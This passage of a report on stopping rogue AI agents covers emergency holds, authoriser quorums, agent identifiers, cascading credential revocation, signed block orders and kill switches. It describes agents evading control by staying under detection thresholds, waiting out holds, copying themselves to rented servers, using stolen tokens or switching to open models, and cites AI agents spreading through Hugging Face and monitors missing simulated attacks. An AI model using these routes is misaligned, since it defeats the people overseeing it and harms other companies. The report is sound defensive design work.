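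The protection against corruption is also doubtful. Kurishita describes the Federation's membership as diverse, but expects the agents that detect threats to be "distilled" from Federation agents, that is, to be smaller models trained to imitate them. Something that fools a detector might then fool the voters meant to check its work. If all the voters ran on one underlying model, a single hidden instruction might corrupt every one of them. A 5 per cent chance of that would mean a 5 per cent chance of a corrupt decision, however many votes the rule required.

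Mixing models from several developers would help, though models trained on similar text may still share weaknesses. Adding people would probably help more, since what fools a model often doesn't fool a person. However, Kurishita would give human input a weight in the Federation's decisions without letting people override them.

The near-unanimity rule also doesn't cover commands to a domain, which matter most to the furniture maker. The network's agents can block a rogue agent's communications under their ordinary powers. The design therefore in effect requires more agreement for harsher measures, but it doesn't specify how much agreement intermediate measures need.

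### A hold first and a decision afterwards

The usual way to handle this trade-off is to impose a temporary hold immediately and collect the approvals while it lasts. This works only if the network has agreed the rules with its members beforehand, because there is no time to negotiate them during an emergency. The rules should specify which signs trigger a hold, how long it can last, who can confirm it and what happens if nobody does.

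Suppose the purchasing agent makes thousands of failed login attempts on another company's system, and a second, independent check also flags it. The agreed rules then trigger an automatic 30-minute hold, which any two of the seven authorisers can extend to six hours. At least two can be reached within ten minutes 99.96 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two are corrupted is 4.4 per cent, but two could halt only one agent, for at most six hours. Four authorisers could keep the agent blocked for a week, and it would take six to fully shut down the model behind it.

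A hold makes the larger quorums more practical because it gives authorisers time to wake up. If each authoriser's chance of being reachable rises from 80 per cent within ten minutes to 95 per cent within six hours, the chance of assembling six rises from 58 to 96 per cent, while the risk of corruption stays at 0.00001 per cent.

ZKsync, a network built on Ethereum, uses a system like this. ZKsync's *Schedule 3* allows three of the eight council members to freeze the network for 12 hours, but requires six for a seven-day freeze. On the assumptions used above, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least three members can be reached within ten minutes, and a 0.6 per cent chance that at least three are corrupted. For at least six members, the chances are 80 per cent and 0.00004 per cent. An emergency change to the software needs approval from six council members, five members of a separate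 body called the Guardians and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation.

The council could defeat the purpose of a short freeze by renewing it twice a day. ZKsync prevents this by requiring the three bodies to approve an emergency change before the council can start another round of freezes. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 2*, anyone may lift a freeze once its time is up, so the network can't stay frozen just because the council fails to act. Keeping a council available also costs money. A 2026 proposal to ZKsync voters set each member's pay at $3,000 a month.

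Automatic holds could overwhelm the people who have to confirm them. The detector described earlier would raise about 1,010 alerts for every million agents. At 20 minutes per alert, each participating authoriser would need nearly 340 hours to review them all, and would probably start approving holds without reading the cases. An independent second check would leave about 11 cases, which each authoriser could review in less than four hours.

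The rules also have to specify whether a hold lapses or continues when no authoriser answers. If it lapses, the purchasing agent may resume attacking suppliers, but if it continues, anyone who can jam the authorisers' phones can keep an innocent company's agent offline. Letting the hold lapse is the better default for a purchasing agent, since the suppliers have had time to defend themselves. That is less clear for an agent that could do irreversible damage overnight.

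### Accidents and hostile agents

In a 2026 framework for catastrophic loss of control, Gruetzemacher reserves automatic circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, which helps to show when a quick reset is safe. In an accident, the trouble comes from systems that interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, so breaking the connection stops it, and people can then investigate and reconnect. Besides stock-market halts, Gruetzemacher cites power grids that disconnect automatically when their frequency becomes abnormal and nuclear reactors that shut down when they exceed safe limits.

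Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until people have verified that it worked, because an AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt to whatever they do. Each harsher step would need approval at a higher level. The most extreme steps, such as shutting down power infrastructure, would need approval from the highest political authority and very strong evidence. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

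Suppose two purchasing agents keep raising their bids against each other for the same timber. A short hold would stop them, and both companies could restart once they had capped the bids. But if a hijacker controls one of the agents, the hijacker can wait for the hold to end. At 11 p.m. it may not be clear which has happened. The network can apply the same automatic hold in both cases and leave the authorisers to decide what would justify releasing the agent. A corrected setting might be enough after an accident, but a suspected hijacking should require proof that the hijacker no longer has access.

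A hostile agent might also learn the thresholds that trigger a hold and stay just below them. The network could publish the kinds of behaviour that lead to a hold but keep the exact thresholds secret, though companies would then know less about what they had agreed to.

Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility of defaulting to the most drastic shutdown if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Whatever its merits in an existential emergency, that default would be dangerous for ordinary orders, because with a quorum of six, the network would fail to assemble enough authorisers within ten minutes in more than 40% of emergencies.

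### How a security council froze stolen money

Arbitrum's freeze shows how a large quorum works in practice. Holders of Arbitrum's tokens normally vote on changes, which takes at least 27 days, or 42 for software changes. Arbitrum DAO lets its 12-member security council bypass the vote if nine members approve, but only in a true security emergency, and the council must publish a report afterwards. If, as before, each member has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes and a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, at least nine would be reachable in time in about 79 per cent of emergencies, and nine would almost never be corrupted.

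After the Kelp theft on April 18, about $71 million of the stolen money moved to an address on Arbitrum. The council froze it late on April 20, Eastern time, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing. The transaction temporarily changed the network's software so that the council could move the money without the thief's private key, and restored the original in the same step. The money can now move only if Arbitrum's voters decide to release it.

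ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that law enforcement gave the council information about the thief's identity. Even so, one member, quoted by Travers Smith, described "countless hours of debates" before the council acted.

Two days is much faster than a 42-day vote, but it would have been too slow at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents spread in less than 13 hours. The quorum figures also have a weakness, as the debate shows: they cover how many people answer the phone, but those people may still need hours to decide. Arbitrum's council had time for a long debate because the thief had left the money where it was.

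Agreeing on rules beforehand did not end the arguments either. Arbitrum's constitution gives, as an example of an emergency, a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the network, but the thieves had exploited a weakness in Kelp's system. The wording is loose enough to cover both cases. A response network that wanted fewer disputes could list "attacks launched from the network against others" as a separate ground for emergency action.

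Several of the council's advantages would not carry over to block orders. The council controls Arbitrum's software, so it can carry out its own decisions, whereas a response network needs the furniture maker or a cloud company to act. Anyone can trace stolen money on a public blockchain, but the purchasing agent's records are private. Arbitrum can also return frozen money to its owner, while a factory that runs out of timber because of a block can't recover the lost week. Arbitrum's users had at least chosen a network with a security council, although Travers Smith suspect many didn't know what it could do. The furniture maker might never have joined the response network.

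### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

American nuclear command has a similar double aim. The Congressional Research Service describes a system meant to let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis and to prevent unauthorised or accidental use. The two-person rule serves only the second aim, by requiring at least two people for many tasks so that nobody acting alone can carry out a wrong or unauthorised procedure. In missile silos, the equipment enforces the rule. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, describes two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both within the time allowed.

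The second person must be able to check the first. Under AFI 91-104, the US Air Force's 2013 instruction on the rule, both people must have passed a reliability programme, completed safety training and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) also requires people to identify unreliable colleagues and to report medical or other problems that could affect their own work. A response network could adopt much of this. An authoriser who can't read a server log adds little protection. For short holds, two trained people on duty every night would be more dependable than seven people asleep at home.

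*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that only the president can order the use of the weapons, a decision the rule does not govern. With a quorum of one out of seven, by contrast, six other people can act if one is missing. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI later recovered the card from a bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months.

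Nuclear weapons and rogue agents differ most in what happens when the two people disagree. With a weapon, doing nothing is usually safe, so it makes sense to let either person stop the procedure. But if the purchasing agent is attacking suppliers, doing nothing lets the attack continue. Even for nuclear weapons, the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) lets people depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens personnel or the security of a weapon.

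The two-person rule also offers little protection when both people make the same mistake. Two analysts looking at the same false alert could both approve a bad order, just as Bybit's signers did. The rule suits a full shutdown better than a hold on one agent. If switching off a model would halt thousands of businesses, it is usually worth waiting for a second person to examine the evidence separately.

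## Naming the agent and sending the order

Once its authorisers have approved a block, the response network has to tell the furniture maker which agent to cut off. "Your purchasing agent" is too vague if the company runs ten of them. The company also needs a way to check that the order is genuine before switching anything off.

### What an identifier picks out

People use "the agent's identity" for several things. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process and the permission that a person or company has granted. An order could name any of them. Naming the model amounts to a full shutdown, because the same model may serve thousands of other companies. The configuration, meaning the instructions and tools that turn a general model into a purchasing agent, may be running in three factories at once, so naming it could stop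 the agent in all three. Naming the running process is very precise, but the furniture maker's software may restart the agent under a new process number a minute later. The permission is usually the best thing to name, because the agent needs it to log in anywhere and it can be traced to a person or company that can answer for the agent.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how one commercial product identifies and blocks agents. A company first registers each agent under a unique ID. Its login system then writes that ID into a token, a signed digital pass that the agent presents with each request. The software blocks the agent if the ID in its token exactly matches one on a list of blocked IDs, so an order against "purchasing-7" would not stop "purchasing-07". The response network therefore has to copy the ID from a record, such as the supplier's login logs, rather than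 rely on a description.

Many companies have no such identifier to copy. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today mostly hold secrets that anyone can copy and that give access to far more than the agent needs. It proposes keeping each key in hardware so that nobody can copy it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) instead describes an intermediary that holds the passwords and logs in for the agent. Blocking the agent might then take only a single instruction to the intermediary.

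### From person to agent to sub-agent

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing manager lets the purchasing agent spend up to $50,000 a month on timber. The agent passes on some of this authority. It creates a sub-agent that can read suppliers' prices but can't buy anything, and it lets a freight agent at a haulage firm book lorries for up to $2,000 a time. Each credential refers to the one it came from and should allow no more than that one does.

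Following the chain upward from the freight agent should lead to the purchasing manager, but long chains are hard to check. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, handles one step well, but Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying several. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it.

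The chain also makes it possible to stop several agents at once. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this a "legal kill switch". Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), companies would register each agent and tie it to an identified legal person, and each participating company would run a checkpoint that allows or refuses the agent's dealings. When the furniture maker revokes the purchasing agent's credential, the credentials of the price-reading sub-agent and the freight agent also become invalid, because they derive from it. The haulage firm's checkpoint refuses further bookings as soon as it receives notice of the revocation. Without that notice, it keeps accepting the credential until the credential expires. An outside order could trigger the revocation, since the permitted triggers include "a determination of a binding authority".

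Telling the agent's trading partners also matters legally. Blycha and colleagues explain that under the common law, a company can remain bound by a deal its agent makes with someone who hasn't heard that the agent's authority has ended. The furniture maker might have to pay for timber that a revoked agent ordered at midnight. AULA is still a design, and the questions Blycha and colleagues leave open include its threat model and empirical testing.

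### Cutting off too much or too little

Suppose the furniture maker's sales agent has also authorised the freight agent to deliver finished tables. If the company cuts off every agent below the purchasing agent, including the freight agent, the tables stay in the warehouse. The company can also cut off too few agents. If it searches only its own records, it may miss a driver-scheduling agent that the freight agent has created at the haulage firm.

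Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority. They treat each agent as a point and each grant of authority as an arrow, starting from the people or systems that everyone trusts to grant it. Let *G* be the whole diagram and *e* the grant that the company withdraws. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to one of those starting points. The agents to cut off are:

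*T* = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn grant. Withdrawing the manager's grant to the purchasing agent cuts off that agent and the price-reading sub-agent. The freight agent and the driver scheduler keep working for the sales side. If the company also withdraws the sales agent's grant to the freight agent, the freight agent and the driver scheduler have to stop too. Software that worked out the two withdrawals separately would miss this, because neither withdrawal alone is enough to stop them.

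The team tested the rule on multi-agent software by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for 500 runs in total. In 13 of the 25 combinations, some agent had more than one source of authority, and in eight the sharing crossed organisations. Cutting off whole branches would have wrongly stopped shared agents in 320 cases, and the rule avoided this in all of them. These were test workflows, so the figures don't show how common sharing is in ordinary business.

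The rule determines which agents still have authority, but some of them may be unsafe. A hijacked purchasing agent could have passed malicious instructions to the freight agent, which still has valid authority from the sales agent. So an order should specify whether to suspend shared agents until someone checks them.

### What a cascade can't reach

A rogue purchasing agent might copy itself to a rented server and open new accounts there. The copy's credentials don't derive from the original's, so they would still work after the original's were revoked. Under AULA, participating companies would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, but the copy could still trade with or attack everyone else.

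Even if the furniture maker has withdrawn every permission it gave the purchasing agent, the agent can still log in to the supplier's website if it knows the password to an account shared with nine others. Identifiers can also point to the wrong party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found credentials belonging to its users, and an order based on the name attached to one of those credentials would have cut off a victim.

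The agent may already have left work for another system to complete, such as a message in a queue, a reservation, or a job scheduled for Monday morning. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested this case in software. An action the agent had already scheduled went ahead after they cancelled the task, and also after they revoked the agent's authority centrally. It failed when they also put a barrier at the service that would carry it out.

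Agents may also rely on permissions they checked long ago. Reid and colleagues give the example of a manager who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects the limit partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

### Agents with no authority in common

The furniture maker and the haulage firm could agree on a shared system of identifiers, but Reid and colleagues argue that on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to issue them. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify agents that people run themselves. Investigations also stall when they cross from one company to another, because each firm logs what its own agents do and nobody can join the logs without shared identifiers.

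One party can also operate under many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Blocking one of those agents might barely inconvenience its owner.

Websites once had a similar problem with certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity. Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing them free and automatically, but Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents. Even if one existed, withdrawing an identity would be difficult, because there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but they don't suit agents that run for months.

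When the response network can't identify an agent, it has to name a place instead, such as an internet address or a rented server, and send the order to whoever controls that place. Such an order is more likely to hurt bystanders, because several customers may share an address.

### A sample order

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, lists what a notice that changes a credential's status should contain: the credential, its holder, the old and new status, the reason, a sequence number and the time. An authorised party has to produce it. A block order needs most of this plus a scope, the approvals and an end date. Suppose an automatic hold began at 22:40 and the authorisers want to extend it to six hours. Their order might look like this:

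| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Agent "purchasing-07", credential 4471, which the furniture maker issued |
| Action | Suspend the credential; keep the agent's files and logs |
| Scope | Includes credentials derived from 4471. Suspend shared agents for one hour while staff check them. Leave other purchasing agents running |
| Reason | 6,200 failed logins at a timber supplier since 21:50; an independent second check agrees; evidence attached |
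| Issuer | The response network, under the emergency clause of its membership agreement |
| Approvals | Authoriser 2 at 22:51 and authoriser 5 at 22:54 |
| Sequence number | 118 |
| Start | On receipt, but no later than 23:51 UTC on Saturday, January 9, 2027 |
| Expiry | 04:40 UTC on Sunday, January 10, 2027 |

The order suspends the agent's credential rather than revoking it, because the block may turn out to be a mistake. *OpenAgenet* treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as separate operations, and the rules may forbid issuing a new one after a full revocation.

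The target could also be larger. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) distinguishes between withdrawing one credential, withdrawing a link in a delegation chain and withdrawing an issuer's key. Withdrawing the furniture maker's key would stop the company from issuing valid credentials to any agent. That would be suitable if an attacker had taken over the company's whole login system, but far too broad for one misbehaving agent.

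### What the furniture maker checks

The furniture maker's software can run most of the checks almost instantly, starting with the signatures. The network signs the order with a private key, and the furniture maker tests the signature with the matching public key, which it should have obtained when it joined. If anybody has changed even one character of the order, the test fails. Each authoriser must also sign the complete order. Otherwise someone could take two approvals for blocking purchasing-07 and attach them to an order against purchasing-08.

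The software then counts the approvals. Two signatures from the same authoriser count as one. A six-hour block needs approval from two of the seven authorisers, and a block that expires in a week needs four.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is still an authoriser. *Provable Authority* (2026) similarly points out that a credential's signature and expiry date can't show whether anyone has revoked it since it was issued. Checking for revocation requires a live answer or a recent signed statement. The furniture maker therefore needs an up-to-date signed list of authorisers. Otherwise, someone who resigned on Friday could approve an order on Saturday.

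A genuine order can do harm if someone sends it again. Suppose the network lifts a block at 23:20 with order 119, and at 23:40 an attacker resends order 118, which imposed the block. Every signature is valid and the order has not expired. The software still rejects it, because for each agent it obeys only the order with the highest sequence number it has received. If the network numbers its orders to each company separately, a company can also tell from a gap in the sequence that it has missed one.

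It is harder to automate the check on whether the issuer has the power to give the order. The software can hold a list of what the membership agreement allows, such as suspending an agent that attacks other companies, and refuse everything else. It can't assess a disputed legal claim. According to Perez, the US government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. Perez also cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take its model down. A lawyer would have to check an order like that, and in this case would have had very little time.

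The company can easily check the dates as long as its clock is right. If the sample order arrives at midnight, the company should refuse it because the approvals are more than an hour old, even though the block would still have more than four hours left to run. The network should then ask the authorisers again.

### Acknowledging, refusing and escalating

A company can truthfully report that it has received an order while the agent carries on. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, the control points through which an agent's requests pass. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still accepted the revocation, stored it and reported success, but its gateways never received it. Of the 225 requests in the test, 112 were assigned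 to those gateways, and all 112 took effect.

The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the team repeated the experiment on a second set of machines. The 50 per cent failure rate only reflects how the team divided up the requests, so it isn't an estimate of how often such faults occur. The team also let an agent choose its own actions on a similar system. The agent made 145 changes to files and databases after the revocation when the fault was present, and none when it was absent.

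The furniture maker should therefore reply twice. The first reply can immediately confirm that the order has arrived and passed the checks. The second should report the agent blocked only when every control point has confirmed the block and nobody has seen the agent act since. Zhu and Wang would allow three answers on whether an agent's authority has really gone: yes, no and cannot tell. Under their rules, "cannot tell" never becomes "yes" because time has run out. The network may often receive "cannot tell", because some outside services provide no way to check.

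If the company refuses, it should name the check that failed, because the network has to respond differently in each case. A bad signature suggests a forgery, so somebody should phone the company. If the company has no agent called purchasing-07, the network may have misread a log and can send a corrected order under a new number. If the company replies that it can't block this agent without stopping nine others, the authorisers have to decide whether the wider block is worth it. A dispute over the network's powers may have to go to court, and the law or the membership agreement should settle whether the company must obey in the meantime.

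The network also needs to decide how long to wait for a reply to an order before taking further steps. It might phone the recipient after five minutes and, after fifteen, turn to the cloud company that hosts the agent. Turning to the cloud company would require a separate order with its own approvals, because the company may be able to stop the agent only by switching off other software too.

### How revocations travel today

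The web already has a system for sending revocations between organisations. A certificate authority issues a website's certificate, and as *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) explains, typically only the issuer can revoke it. Under that rule, the response network couldn't revoke the furniture maker's credentials itself. However, a certificate can name another key that can revoke it. The furniture maker could name the network's key in its agents' credentials when it joins, thereby consenting in advance.

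Certificate authorities publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked. A program with yesterday's list will accept a certificate that its issuer revoked this morning. *zk-X509* (2026) puts the longest delay at about 24 hours for most issuers and up to 72 for some in South Korea. Both delays are longer than the time OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

A browser can avoid the delay by checking a certificate's status with the certificate authority at the moment of use. Browsers have traditionally accepted the certificate if they get no reply, because otherwise one overloaded server could make thousands of websites unreachable. But this means an attacker who controls the connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check.

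The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, has approved a faster method called Shared Signals. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list Apple, Disney and Thales among the companies involved. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines signed messages that one organisation sends another when, for instance, a login session should end. The sender can push each message out immediately, or the receiver can collect them. If a message is lost, the receiver has no reason to end the session, so access continues.

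Shared Signals could carry a block order, but it wouldn't make the order binding. Each group of users decides whether receivers must act on a message or can treat it as information only. Temporary blocks are also awkward to send, because the standard forbids the usual expiry field, to prevent confusion with other kinds of token, and has receivers ignore any field they don't understand. If the network added its own expiry field, a company with older software might apply the block and ignore the end date. Members would have to agree on the format beforehand and reject any order with a field they can't read. Similarly, the standard already requires a receiver to discard a message if it can't process a part of the target that the sender has marked as critical.

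### Carry on or stop when the channel fails

If the furniture maker receives nothing from the network for an hour, there may be no orders, or somebody may have cut the line. The network can remove the doubt by sending a short signed message every minute with the number of its latest order. If those messages stop, the company knows the channel is down. Any block already in force can run until its expiry date, but the company has to decide what its other agents should do.

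If agents keep running when the channel fails, an attacker can protect a rogue agent by jamming the channel. If they stop, an attacker who jams the channel or a technician who misconfigures a server can halt the agents of every member company at once. The channel would then work as a kill switch that can be used without an authoriser's approval.

For ordinary agents, carrying on is the better default. In the earlier example, a narrow block was justified if the chance that the agent was dangerous exceeded 4 per cent. If 10 agents in a million are rogue, the chance for a randomly chosen agent is 0.001 per cent, which is 4,000 times too low. Even the less disruptive temporary hold needed a chance of 0.8 per cent, 800 times the base rate. A failed channel is some evidence of an attack, but most failures are probably ordinary faults.

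The balance changes for an agent that could do enormous or irreversible damage. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which work only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still live. This limits how long a sub-agent can keep running after its parent loses authority. The heartbeat interval is a compromise. With a 15-minute interval, a revoked agent can run for about 15 minutes at most, but a 20-minute fault stops every agent that depends on the heartbeat.

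The furniture maker can set different defaults for different things its agent does. In *Provable Authority*, the maximum age of a status check depends partly on the risk of the transaction. Without contact, the purchasing agent might be allowed to compare prices for a day and place small orders for an hour, but it would need fresh confirmation before spending $20,000 or logging in to a new supplier's system. Jamming the channel would then be less useful to a rogue agent and do less harm to an innocent company.

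### Why the signing keys have to change

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. Most digital signatures today rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but that a large enough quantum computer could. Somebody might also find a faster method that works on ordinary computers. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published post-quantum signature standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A response network should move its own keys and its authorisers' keys to standards like these before anyone can break the old signatures.

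If all seven authorisers use the same signature algorithm and it is broken, a quorum offers no protection, because anyone who can forge one signature can forge as many as the order needs. The forger could also send a false order lifting the block on a rogue agent.

Issuing new keys won't be enough while companies still accept the old ones, because a forger would sign the old way. The network needs a date after which every member refuses old signatures. It may also have to change algorithms again. The main US post-quantum signature standard relies on lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied for less time than the mathematics behind the older signatures, and somebody may still find a weakness in them. In AULA, each record names the algorithm used to sign it, so a country can change algorithms without redesigning the system. A network could also require every order to carry two signatures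 based on unrelated mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both.

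## Carrying out the block, from credentials to electric power

The furniture maker has checked order 118 and accepted it as genuine, so somebody now has to stop purchasing-07. The agent needs passwords to log in to other companies' systems, a model to choose its next step, and tools and a network connection to carry that step out. It also needs a rented server and electricity to run the server's chips. Taking away any one of these could stop the agent, but some are shared more widely than others. Its passwords may be its own, while the electricity also runs everyone else's software in the data centre.

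### Matching the measure to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort the places where somebody could stop an AI system into "intervention levels", which roughly follow the layers of technology the system needs. Each level has at least one intervention owner and a range of possible actions, from narrow to broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Intervening at a deeper layer therefore doesn't always have a broader effect. Disconnecting one chip might disrupt fewer people than suspending a company's cloud account.

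CSET's first question in choosing a measure is where the incident comes from. For purchasing-07, the supplier's login records point to the furniture maker. The least disruptive measure is probably to suspend the agent's credentials and its access to the model. The furniture maker controls the credentials, but a software firm may control access to the model, so the response network needs a night-time phone number for both companies. Staff can then watch whether the login attempts stop. They should also check with other suppliers, because the agent may only have changed targets.

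The measures needed depend on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that filtering addresses, restricting access to the model or disconnecting chips could stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial AI model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more people to coordinate them. Nobody may be able to tell where such an incident is coming from.

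The table compares the main layers. Where no maker has published a speed, the entry is a rough estimate that assumes someone is on duty.

| Layer | Intervention owner | What the block does | How quickly it works | What survives | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The company that issued them, and the services that accept them | Stops the agent logging in | Seconds if services check each time; otherwise when the current token expires | Passwords nobody knows about; attacks that need no login | Agents that share the login |
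| Access to the model | The model's developer, or whoever runs the gateway to it | Stops the agent getting new decisions | Milliseconds to seconds after the decision to block (makers' figures) | The agent's program and passwords; any other model it can reach | Few people, if the gateway can pick out the agent |
| Tools and network | Tool providers, internet providers, websites under attack | Stops the agent's requests getting through | Minutes for one known address; hours or more for every route | The agent itself, and any route left open | Others who use the same address or tool |
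| Cloud account | The customer or the cloud company | Shuts down the agent's server | Minutes | Copies held elsewhere | Everything else in the account |
| Chips | The data-centre operator; a licensing body, under one proposal | Stops the computing | As soon as staff can disconnect them; with a licence, at the next renewal | Copies on other chips | Everyone whose work uses those chips |
| Data centre's power | The utility for the grid; the data-centre operator for backup generators | Shuts down the building | Possibly days, because of court proceedings and backup power | Copies in other buildings | Every customer in the building |

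### Suspending the credentials

Credentials are usually the best place to start because the furniture maker can suspend one agent's credential and leave everything else running. Suspending it may still take several steps. Okta, which sells login systems, describes its kill switch for AI agents as manual, so suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger it. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its tokens.

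The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but one it already holds may keep working at any service that doesn't check back with the login system. If tokens last an hour and the agent received one at 22:39, it might still be able to place timber orders for 59 minutes after the administrator finishes at 22:40.

Companies also hesitate to cancel credentials when they don't know what depends on them. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm GitGuardian that 64 per cent of the working passwords and keys it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the figure suggests that many companies leave credentials alone for years. A furniture maker that has never tested what happens when it suspends purchasing-07 may be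 reluctant to suspend it on a Saturday night.

Suspending the credential may not even stop the attack that led to the order. The agent is guessing passwords on a supplier's login page, which requires no credential. To stop the guessing, the furniture maker has to cut the agent off from its model or from the network.

### Cutting off the model

The program that runs an agent repeatedly queries a model for the next step. If the model stops responding, the program may finish a job it has already started, but it receives no new instructions. A gateway between a company's agents and the model can block one agent's requests and pass on the rest.

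MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch uses a set of rules called Rogue Agent Detection to monitor traffic and flag signs of trouble, such as leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges or instructions that an attacker has planted. A member of staff then reviews the agent's history and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent. Quarantine blocks the agent at every gateway where the company has applied the kill-switch rule. The software logs who made the decision, and MuleSoft says staff can undo a mistaken quarantine "in seconds".

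According to MuleSoft's launch announcement, the only way to stop an agent on most platforms is to tear down the software environment in which it runs, which takes several minutes and also stops every healthy agent there. With the new product, staff can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in a serious emergency, a customer's whole account.

The block itself may be fast, but according to MuleSoft's documentation, nothing is quarantined until a person has reviewed it. In the sample order, the agent made 6,200 failed logins in the 50 minutes before the hold, or about 124 a minute. At that rate, it could make another 3,700 attempts if the reviewer took half an hour to reach a computer, so making the block a few seconds faster would make little difference.

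The product also depends on careful preparation. If the furniture maker has three gateways and applies the rule to only two, purchasing-07 can keep operating through the third. The detection and blocking rules identify an agent by the same field in its token, so an agent using a stolen token could evade both and get the token's owner quarantined.

Other security firms are building similar controls. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced an AI Kill Switch that controls access to AI models, and described it as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents across its products. A response network might find it easier to work with a few such firms than with thousands of their customers. However, each firm would then be another party that an attacker could deceive.

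Blocking the model can also stop copies of the agent if the model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps it on servers the developer controls. If the purchasing agent copied its program to a rented server in another country, the copy would still have to send its requests to the developer, which could refuse them if it recognised the copy. This protection disappears if the copy can switch to a model that anyone can download.

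### A watchdog in separate hardware

A hijacker who takes over the agent's server may be able to switch off security software running on it. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) tries to prevent this with its Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts. The OpenShell program runs each agent in a sandbox and checks its outgoing requests. Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware, a BlueField-4 data processing unit, which has its own processor and handles the server's network traffic.

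*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a reference design in which the BlueField-4 unit sits on the server's only path to the model. A gateway on the unit decrypts the agent's messages and checks each request against the customer's rules. Another component reads the server's memory from outside to check whether anyone has tampered with the agent's software. AI models also monitor the agent's behaviour for changes. NVIDIA says that when Sentry finds a violation, it can contain the agent "within milliseconds". Sentry also keeps records designed to reveal tampering.

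Sentry doesn't rely on the agent to report its own behaviour, and it can base decisions on more than the name on a token. It is therefore a useful addition to a credential block, as long as one stolen administrator password doesn't give an attacker control of both.

A block that takes milliseconds helps only once something has detected the agent. Axios reports on a different system, the monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and reliably caught only eight. Newer monitors may do better.

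Sentry also protects only servers that have the hardware. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Sentry is an optional part of the platform. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform when it launched in September. By December 1, NVIDIA had named IBM, Palantir and several other companies that had adopted OpenShell, but a company can use OpenShell without Sentry. If purchasing-07 moves to an ordinary rented server, neither OpenShell nor Sentry will cover it there.

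### Blocking tools and network routes

A tool provider can stop an agent from doing one harmful thing while leaving it free to do other things. For example, a payment service could refuse purchases by purchasing-07 but let it go on comparing prices. This helps if the agent has been overspending, but it doesn't stop the password guessing, which requires only an internet connection.

The supplier can block the internet address that the guesses come from. It doesn't need an order to do that, and it can act in minutes. But any of the furniture maker's other agents that use the same address would lose access too. The rogue agent could also switch to another address, as OpenAI's agents could have done when they had two routes to the internet.

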